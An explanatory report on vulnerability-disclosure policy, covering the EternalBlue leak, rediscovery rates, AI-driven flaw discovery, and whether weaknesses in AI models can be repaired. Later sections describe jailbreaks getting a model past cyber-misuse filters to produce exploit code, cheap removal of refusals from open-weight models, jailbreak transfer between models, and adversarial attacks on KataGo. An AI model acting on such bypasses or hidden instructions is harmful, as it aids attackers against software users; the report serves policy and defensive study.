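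Britain's equities process already has an outside check. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees British surveillance, can inspect how it works. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published the process in November 2018. Like the American charter, it starts from a presumption of disclosure. GCHQ runs the process itself, with its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, in a leading role, so an intelligence agency is even more directly involved in the decisions than in the United States. Australia and Canada have since published policies too.

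### Should Congress write the process into law?

Schwartz and Knake thought the process was working as intended in 2016 but warned that a later administration could undercut it unless the government formalised it. The new charter partly formalised the process by publishing the criteria, though a president can still rewrite the charter.

In May 2017 WannaCry, a self-spreading attack later attributed to North Korea, used a leaked NSA exploit to infect computers around the world. Days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the review board by law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair. The bill did not pass, and Congress later settled for the reporting requirement.

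A statute would be harder for a president to discard, but also harder to adapt. That would be a drawback if AI produces the flood of newly found flaws that Healey and Daniel expect. Congress could avoid much of this problem by putting only the duty to submit flaws, the presumption of disclosure and an independent audit into the statute, and leaving the deadlines and membership to the president.

### The case for keeping some flaws

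Tait and Aitel object to the process from the other side. They argue that American hacking operations already face more scrutiny than those of rival states, and that further limits would leave the United States at a disadvantage. As more of the world's messages are encrypted, police and spies increasingly need flaws that let them break into the phones and computers at either end.

The NSA argued in 2015, as Daniel had after Heartbleed, that disclosure can deprive the government of valuable intelligence, including a chance to discover "even more dangerous vulnerabilities" that others are using against American networks. Rob Joyce similarly warned of unilateral disarmament, since adversaries would still have flaws of their own to exploit.

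The fewer other ways an agency has into a target, the more it loses by disclosing a flaw, and if it has none, it may lose everything it was learning. Schwartz and Knake think police may be justified in keeping a flaw secret, at least until an investigation ends, if the messages they lawfully intercept through it are the investigation's only source of information. A review group appointed by President Obama was stricter, recommending in 2013 that the government use zero-days only briefly, in rare cases and for high-priority intelligence.

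Both positions make the length of secrecy central to the decision. It is also the figure that the government has never published.

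## What happened when EternalBlue leaked?

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, and then somebody stole it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers, who had already released other NSA tools, published the exploit. Attackers soon built it into two of the most damaging malware programs on record, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Both spread widely among computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

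### Five years of use

Most public knowledge of the NSA's deliberations comes from former officials who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017. One called the intelligence that EternalBlue produced "unreal", according to CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years*. SC Magazine reported that the tool was so powerful that some NSA staff wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using it. The staff had good reason to worry, since Windows runs on a large share of the US government's own computers.

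It is unclear whether any other agency had a say in keeping the flaw secret. Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, inferred from the phrase "more than five years" that the NSA found the flaw after the first equities policy took effect in February 2010. The phrase also fits an earlier discovery, which the policy would not have covered. Even if the policy did cover the flaw, the NSA was then deciding for itself whether to disclose the flaws it found, with no annual review.

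### The theft and the warning

The Shadow Brokers first appeared on 12 August 2016, when they invited bids for a collection of NSA "cyber weapons" and released samples. They published more files over the following months. Schneier described them as having links to Russia, but who they are and how they got the tools are still unknown.

The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after these releases began, according to The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to 'Wanna Cry'*. Microsoft issued its patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers released their largest collection, which included EternalBlue. Schneier thinks the warning "prevented a true disaster", because otherwise the exploit would have become public while every affected Windows computer was still vulnerable.

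### How the malware spread by itself

Windows computers in an office share files through a service called Server Message Block, which listens for requests from other computers. EternalBlue exploited mistakes in how older versions of Windows handled these requests. By sending malformed messages, an attacker could make the receiving computer run any program the attacker chose. The attacker did not need a password, and nobody had to open an attachment or click a link.

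Malware that carries such an exploit can look for other computers running the service and install a copy of itself on each, and each copy can then do the same. If every infected computer infects three new ones an hour, one infection becomes four after an hour, 16 after two hours and more than 65,000 after eight, as long as enough unpatched computers are within reach.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking any more machines. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. CyberScoop reported 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries.

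The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the health service in England. The malware infected 34 of them and locked them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but were still disrupted, in some cases because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 patients had an urgent referral for suspected cancer cancelled.

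The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, but this left out follow-up outpatient visits. Officials estimated a total of about 19,500 using the normal ratio of follow-up visits to first appointments. They did not count cancelled appointments at general practices or diverted ambulances. No trust reported harm to a patient, but the incomplete records make this weaker evidence that no one was harmed.

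### NotPetya

On 27 June attackers released NotPetya, mainly through a corrupted update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. It soon spread from Ukrainian offices to the networks of multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack.

NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, as The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reported on the day of the attack. But it also spread by collecting passwords from an infected computer and using them to log in to others. The patch didn't prevent this, because a patched computer still accepts a valid password. Ledgett (2017), in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, wrote that password theft caused most of the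 damage. Ledgett had been the NSA's deputy director until that April and so had an interest in playing down the exploit's role, but NotPetya did spread through stolen passwords, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the damage to EternalBlue.

The usual estimate of that cost is more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired in 2018 that this was the White House's assessment. The White House does not appear to have published how it reached the figure. Individual companies' losses are better documented. Wired listed $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for the delivery company FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. With three other companies, the listed losses came to about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the White House total cannot be checked against them.

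### Earlier losses of NSA tools

Other outsiders had obtained NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers did. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) investigated an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, a Chinese hacking group. The exploit, which they named Jian, gave full control of a Windows computer to an intruder who already had limited access. It gathered many details about the version of Windows but used only three of them, as if someone had taken it from a larger toolkit.

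Itkin and Cohen, of the security firm Check Point, searched for other programs with one of Jian's distinctive internal tables and found it in NSA files from 2013 that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Jian's core dated from October 2014, two and a half years before that leak, so Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the NSA's actual files and copied the exploit. The group used its copy from at least 2015 until early 2017, when the American defence company Lockheed Martin detected it and told Microsoft. Lockheed Martin's involvement suggests at least one target was American.

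Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that another Chinese group, Buckeye, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Buckeye got in by combining a zero-day of its own with a second flaw in Windows file sharing that two of the NSA's leaked exploits also used. Microsoft did not patch the second flaw until March 2017.

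Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack, and considers this more likely than a breach of an NSA server or a leak by an insider. If so, the NSA exposed the tools by using them, and better security at its headquarters would not have prevented this.

Neither group announced what it had. Symantec reported the 2016 attacks only in 2019. Under the present rule, an agency must report when it learns that others are exploiting a flaw it has retained, but this is a weak safeguard because a competent spy service will try to hide that it is using the flaw.

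### Retention, theft or slow patching?

The damage from WannaCry had several causes, and removing any one would have reduced it. The NSA kept the flaw secret and failed to protect the exploit, and many organisations did not install the patch. Schneier blames all of these, along with Microsoft for writing the faulty code and the criminals for exploiting it. Ledgett blames the criminals and argues that disclosing every flaw would be "at best naive and at worst dangerous".

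Part of Ledgett's defence is that WannaCry exploited Windows XP, an old version Microsoft no longer supported. XP was a minor part of the problem in the English health service. The National Audit Office found that most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. Only about 5 percent of the health service's equipment still used XP. Some copies of XP were built into devices such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves.

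Ledgett also argues that the attackers would have used other flaws. The attackers could have written ransomware without EternalBlue, but it probably would not have spread as fast. Eric Klonowski, a researcher at the security firm Webroot, told CyberScoop that exploits this serious "only appear once every few years".

The evidence on patching supports Ledgett better. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, but it could not compel them to, and nobody checked whether they had. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. By the evening of 14 May, two days into a national emergency, only 44 percent of general practices had applied the necessary patches. Trusts could also have protected themselves by setting their firewalls to block the malware's requests from the internet.

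### Would earlier disclosure have prevented it?

If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, Windows users would have had about five years to install the patch before WannaCry, instead of two months. Many would have replaced their computers by then with new ones that already had the corrected code. Microsoft supported Windows XP until 2014, so the patch would have reached XP machines too. Some computers would still have been exposed when WannaCry spread, but almost certainly far fewer. The same patch could also have closed the related flaw that Buckeye used in 2016, if Microsoft had examined the rest of the file-sharing code while fixing the first flaw.

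Disclosing the flaw earlier would have meant giving up several years of intelligence that the NSA considered exceptional. The public cannot judge whether that intelligence outweighed the damage, because the government has never described what it gained.

The NSA could have used the flaw for a limited time and then disclosed it, which would have given up less than disclosing it immediately. Schneier proposes that agencies keep a flaw used for attack for no more than six months, with one six-month extension in exceptional circumstances. Under that rule, the NSA could have used EternalBlue for up to a year. It could also have told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2016, seven months before the patch, when the Shadow Brokers proved that they had NSA tools. Secrecy was worth much less by then. The NSA may not have known at first which tools were missing, but even a suspected theft made it more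 likely that someone else had EternalBlue.

A few more months would have helped organisations that were testing the patch or waiting for a convenient time to install it, but would have done little for a hospital where nobody was acting on the alerts.

### Leaks since 2017

Exploits have kept leaking since the White House published the new VEP charter in November 2017. The clearest case involves Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Peter Williams, a former executive there, admitted selling its secrets to a Russian broker. He stole at least eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

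In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The thefts cost the company an estimated $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The broker, Operation Zero, paid $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, SecurityWeek reported. The US Treasury said that Operation Zero resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, MeriTalk reported. A government that buys exploits depends on its suppliers to keep them secret. If it buys them under non-disclosure agreements, the equities board may never consider the risk of a leak from the supplier.

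The origin of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, is less certain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits for versions of Apple's iOS released between 2019 and 2023. Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, used by a surveillance company's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

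Researchers think Coruna may have begun as an American product, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Google noted that native English speakers seem to have written the comments in the code, but developers in several countries would fit that description. Google could not determine how the kit passed from group to group, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Its analysis does not link Coruna to Williams's sales.

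Coruna also shows how long an exploit can remain useful after a patch. In January 2024, Apple fixed the first flaw that Google identified in the kit, about a year before Google saw anyone use it. Even so, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that was spreading Coruna and similar kits in 2026. The operation targeted people in over 47 countries, and loading the page behind an advertisement was enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone.

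On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update. It did not name the malware, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) gives Coruna and a similar kit called DarkSword as the likely reason. WhatsApp can log people out until they install the update, a power that NHS Digital did not have over hospitals in 2017.

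## How often do others find the same software flaw, and has AI changed that?

The best evidence on how often someone else finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret is still two studies from 2017, which put the chance at about 6 percent and about 13 percent a year. AI has since made flaws much easier to find, so the rate is probably higher now, but nobody appears to have measured it.

The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how likely others are to find it. If nobody else ever will, the public is in danger mainly if the agency lets the flaw leak, but others who find it themselves may use it against the agency's own citizens, who have no patch. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, an equities board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything in the NSA's stockpile. Trey Herr, who worked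 on the study with the higher estimate, told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate should lead agencies to keep fewer flaws or to face closer scrutiny of the ones they keep.

### Two estimates from 2017

The lower estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that got rare access to the records of a private group of exploit writers. The group's 207 exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) calculated how much of this stockpile an owner would discard by periodically removing every flaw that someone else had made public. An owner who checked once a year would discard 5.76 percent in the median year. One who checked every 90 days would discard 0.87 percent each time, and one who waited the full 14 years would discard 40 percent.

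Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, based on the 127 exploits with suitable records. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw or software clearly outlasted the others, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records of reported flaws to count how many flaws had at least two independent finders. When two people report the same flaw independently, the maker often marks the second report as a duplicate or credits both finders. Almost all the flaws examined were ones that makers had rated high or critical in severity.

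| Software | Years | Flaws | Found by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only Neel Mehta, so the figure leaves out even this famous case.

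These are the revised figures from October 2017. The first version, published in July, used more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year, as Naked Security reported. Herr and colleagues then discovered that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also dropped their July suggestion that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

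### Why the estimates differ

RAND counted a flaw as found only if somebody made it public. If a Chinese spy agency had found one of the 207 flaws and kept quiet, RAND would have recorded it as still secret. The equities board should worry about this kind of discovery, so RAND's rate may be too low for the board's purposes.

The Harvard study has biases that could make its estimate too high or too low for flaws that intelligence agencies keep. The people in its records reported flaws to the makers, often for a reward and with similar tools, and they probably found many of the easier ones. Agencies may hold flaws that are harder to find. But Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the maker issued a patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. A retained flaw has no patch, so others can keep finding it for years.

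The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Half of the exploits in RAND's survival analysis were public after about five years, but at a rate of 5.76 percent a year, only a quarter would have been. If the risk is constant, RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5 percent a year, close to the Harvard total. RAND's own results probably differ in part because the survival analysis left out exploits whose fate was uncertain and those disabled by later code changes.

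Herr and colleagues noted that, of five serious flaws in the NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers, someone else had found and used one before the leak. That is 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to establish a rate, and the leaked tools may not be typical of what the agency held.

### From one year to several

Suppose r is the chance that somebody else finds a flaw in any given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it for T years is (1 − r)^T. The chance that somebody does is therefore:

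1 − (1 − r)^T

At RAND's headline rate of 0.057 a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25 percent. At a rate of 0.15, the bottom of the range in the first Harvard version, it is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent. The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years, so even on the lower estimate it accepted about a one-in-four chance that somebody else would find the flaw, in addition to the risk of theft.

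Others may be unlikely to find a given flaw, but if an agency holds 50, they will almost certainly find some, and the agency won't know in advance which ones. It should expect them to find about three in the first year at the lower rate and seven or eight at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, the chance that they find none that year is only about 5 percent.

The formula assumes that the rate is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent, but neither assumption is quite true. More than 60 percent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, although patches prevented many later ones. Discoveries also cluster. The exploit writers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that once somebody discloses a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. A new tool can also raise the rate for every flaw in a stockpile at once.

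### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced such a tool, a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Rob Joyce, who defended the 2017 charter when he was White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote about it that week in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (Joyce, 2026). He reported that the model found decades-old bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and combined browser flaws into working attacks. Its demonstration attacks, he wrote, worked on the first try more than 80 percent of the time.

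Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic set out to harden products from Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Cisco and a few other companies. Joyce welcomed this but pointed out that nobody would give the same attention to industrial controllers, city governments' systems or old business software. He expected adversaries to have similar capabilities within six to eighteen months.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release for July, a record at the time. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. In November, a series of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and other organisations suggested that rushed patching was causing failures.

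Repair is slower than discovery because people still do much of the work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he explained that each report takes hours or days to assess and rarely includes a fix, although fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. AI was less reliable at repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to attack without also changing how the program behaved.

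### The same flaws or different ones?

A hundred thousand new flaws do not by themselves show that the rediscovery rate has risen. If every search found different flaws, the total could rise sharply without others becoming more likely to find any particular secret flaw.

One test suggests that different AI models mostly find different flaws. The security company Echo ran three models on the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same instructions, and threw out false alarms and repeated reports. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reported that this left 121 potential flaws. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reported that AI security tools agreed on only 5 percent of findings, though false alarms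 could explain some of the disagreement.

When searches overlap so little, there are probably many more flaws to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. If two searches each find 50 flaws and have only five in common, the first search found a tenth of the flaws that turned up in the second. It probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, so the program may contain around 500. This estimate is rough because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

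Other tests measure whether models can find a particular flaw that another AI has already found, which is closer to the question the equities board faces. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, all less capable than the leading ones, on 95 AI-discovered flaws. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 84. Three cheap models found 70 between them for $66. The best model found a smaller share in an earlier test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which covered six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. Both tests used software that the testers knew to be flawed, so the models did not have to search all the world's code.

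Echo's result and *HoF-Bench* are compatible, because a small chance of discovery adds up over many searches. If one search has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, two people who each search once will almost never both find it. But if 50 people search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. AI has made searches cheap, so people run many more of them.

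Stenberg listed duplicate reports among the problems at curl, which arise because several people run the same tools. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, another open-source developer, who was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported with the help of AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while preparing a fix.

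However, searches with similar models are not fully independent. A flaw that today's models cannot find may stay hidden through thousands of searches until a better model comes out. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models had the same budget to search parts of Windows. The best found 116 distinct bugs, while the three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. A government with the best model could therefore hold flaws that really are "nobody but us", but only until its rivals catch up.

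The formula can account for this by using a different rate for each year. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5.7 percent in the first year and 30 percent (an invented figure) in each of the next four, after rivals have acquired similar models. The chance over five years would then be 1 − 0.943 × 0.7^4, or 77 percent, instead of the 25 percent that a constant 5.7 percent rate gives.

The effects of a rediscovery also depend on who makes it. If Microsoft finds a flaw that the NSA has retained, the public gets a patch and the agency loses its access. If a criminal group finds it, the group may attack the public while the agency keeps its access. The studies of AI models measure whether a flaw can be found again, but they don't show which of these outcomes will be more common.

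### What Gold Eagle could show

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could provide some of the missing data. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate participants' searches, check the flaws they report and merge duplicates. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, then passes the results to software makers through its existing disclosure system. Companies take part voluntarily.

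*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle's merging of duplicate reports may be more useful to the equities board. Counting how often independent searchers report the same flaw would give the first large measurement of rediscovery since AI took over much of the searching. Officials could also compare incoming reports with the flaws the government has retained, and a match would show that somebody else had found the same flaw.

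### Do plentiful flaws make secrecy harmless?

RAND offered an argument for stockpiling that AI seems to strengthen. If software has so many flaws that an attacker can always find another, fixing one protects people only modestly, and an agency might as well keep the flaw secret. The record numbers of 2026 suggest that flaws are plentiful.

But if flaws are plentiful, an agency can also find another, so it loses little by disclosing one. The argument favours secrecy only if attackers can easily replace a flaw and the agency can't, which is an odd assumption about the NSA. Flaws also aren't interchangeable, since a way into almost every office computer running Windows is worth far more to an attacker than a typical flaw among this year's 100,000 entries.

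Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent as disclosures surged, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google*, an article on the same analysis, that the flaws AI finds are also more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer, as EternalBlue did.

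If agencies submitted 1,200 flaws a year, a board that met monthly for eight hours would have less than five minutes for each, which supports Healey and Daniel's call to change the equities process.

Annual reviews also look too slow when a new model can suddenly make every retained flaw more likely to be found by others. An agency could instead run each new publicly available model on the affected product and disclose any retained flaw that the model finds. It would have to use open-weight models on its own computers or agree to strict terms with a provider. Stanley worried that companies train their models on what users type. If they do, the test could help somebody else find the flaw.

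## Can a weakness in an AI model be fixed, and will others find it?

The provider of a hosted AI model can often block a particular attack within weeks, but no developer has made a model safe against every attack of the same kind. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that other people have downloaded. A weakness in one model often exists in others because developers train them in similar ways, but nobody appears to have measured how often different people discover the same weakness independently.

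The decision to disclose a weakness or keep it secret depends partly on whether it can be fixed and whether others will find it. The VEP favors disclosure by default largely because a software maker can usually remove a flaw once it knows about it. The Heartbleed patch, for example, fixed the flaw without affecting legitimate requests. The remedies available to an AI developer are less satisfactory: it can train the model further, add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model.

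### Training the model again

After learning of an attack, a developer can collect inputs that make it succeed, pair each with the response the model should have given, and train the model on these pairs until it responds correctly. This changes the model's parameters, so every new copy includes the repair. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a summary of a workshop of security and AI specialists, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned that such retraining could be expensive or even infeasible, and could make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Retraining can also alter behaviour unrelated to the attack, so the developer has to spend time testing the whole model again.

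*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example, in which an attacking program learned to fool a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. The program succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts. Further training of the network cut this to 16.2 percent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent. But after training against the repaired network, the attacking program found a different weak point.

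### Filtering what goes in and out

A provider can also add filters without changing the model. These are often smaller AI models, called classifiers, that block requests and responses that look dangerous. Training a small classifier is much quicker than retraining a large model.

Anthropic used this remedy in June 2026. On 9 June it had released a model called Claude Fable 5, with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws anyway and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier was ready by 30 June, 18 days after the US government acted on Amazon's report.

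The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a weak jailbreak can get past the filter without obtaining anything dangerous. Widening this safety margin stops more attacks but inconveniences more customers.

Blocking 99 percent of attempts does less than a patch would. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects anything the technique still obtains to be too vague to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse. But the model behind the filter has not changed, so anyone who finds another way around the filter can exploit the same abilities.

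### Restricting access or withdrawing the model

A developer can also let fewer people use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations doing defensive security work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Restricting access leaves the weakness in place and keeps a useful tool from everyone else. It also works only if the provider knows who its users are.

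Withdrawing a model is the fastest remedy for a weakness in it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government treated every developer this way.

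Withdrawing Fable 5 may have done little to protect anyone. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is right, anyone who wanted the same help could have used another model while Fable 5 was offline.

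### KataGo

The longest public record of attempts to repair one model weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. By 2023 this attacker was winning 97 percent of games, even when KataGo examined thousands of positions before each move.

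Amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of shape. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not recognise the danger in time. A person can easily explain to a novice how to avoid this trap. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and beat several of the best Go programs without a computer's help.

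The researchers had already found a simpler flaw, which made KataGo pass its turn at the wrong moment. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that they could patch that flaw by hand. The ring attack was much harder to stop.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker, which then learned to beat the improved KataGo. They tested both defences against newly trained attackers.

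| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Altered ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Altered ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Another ring attack, trained separately | 81% | under 5% |

The "gift" attack exploited a new flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The rings in the other attacks differed in ways that hardly matter to a human player.

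The third defence used a different neural network design, in case the old design had caused the problem. The new program lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained ring attack.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched longer before each move. The attacker that won 81 percent of games when KataGo's search was limited to 512 steps per move won only 4 percent at 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that another new attack won 65 percent of games at 4,096 steps and 27 percent at 65,536.

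Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single, unchanging attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo, a Go-playing program, to resist them. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings of stones without learning that rings in general can be captured.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added the latest attacks to the practice games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps. No later defence appears to have solved the problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo and studies a different way to avoid such mistakes, using programs that search for a proof of whether a group of stones can survive.

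### Why open-weight models are harder to repair

Anthropic's new classifier took effect for every Fable 5 user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, says that people can also cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters supplied with it.

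Old copies of Windows keep their flaws, as old copies of an open-weight model do, but most computer owners would want the patch if somebody installed it for them. With a jailbreak, the person who has the copy of the model may be the attacker, and will keep the old version because it is vulnerable. A company whose open-weight model follows instructions hidden in emails has good reason to update, because like the Windows owner it is the victim of the flaw.

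Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data so that a jailbreak can extract less of it. They have to do this before releasing the model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this approach worked on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the protection.

A government that tells only the developer about a weakness in an open-weight model may therefore protect few of its users. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends informing users and their security staff as well. They can do some things the developer cannot, such as denying the model access to email or requiring a person to approve payments.

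### Do different models share the same weaknesses?

The ring attack worked on several strong Go programs besides KataGo, including two from Chinese companies, Golaxy and FineArt. Those two are closed-source, but they probably use similar training methods. Even the program with a new network design lost 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

Chatbots also share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks transferred more readily between models that represent information in similar ways. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some strong jailbreaks also transferred between models that were not very similar.

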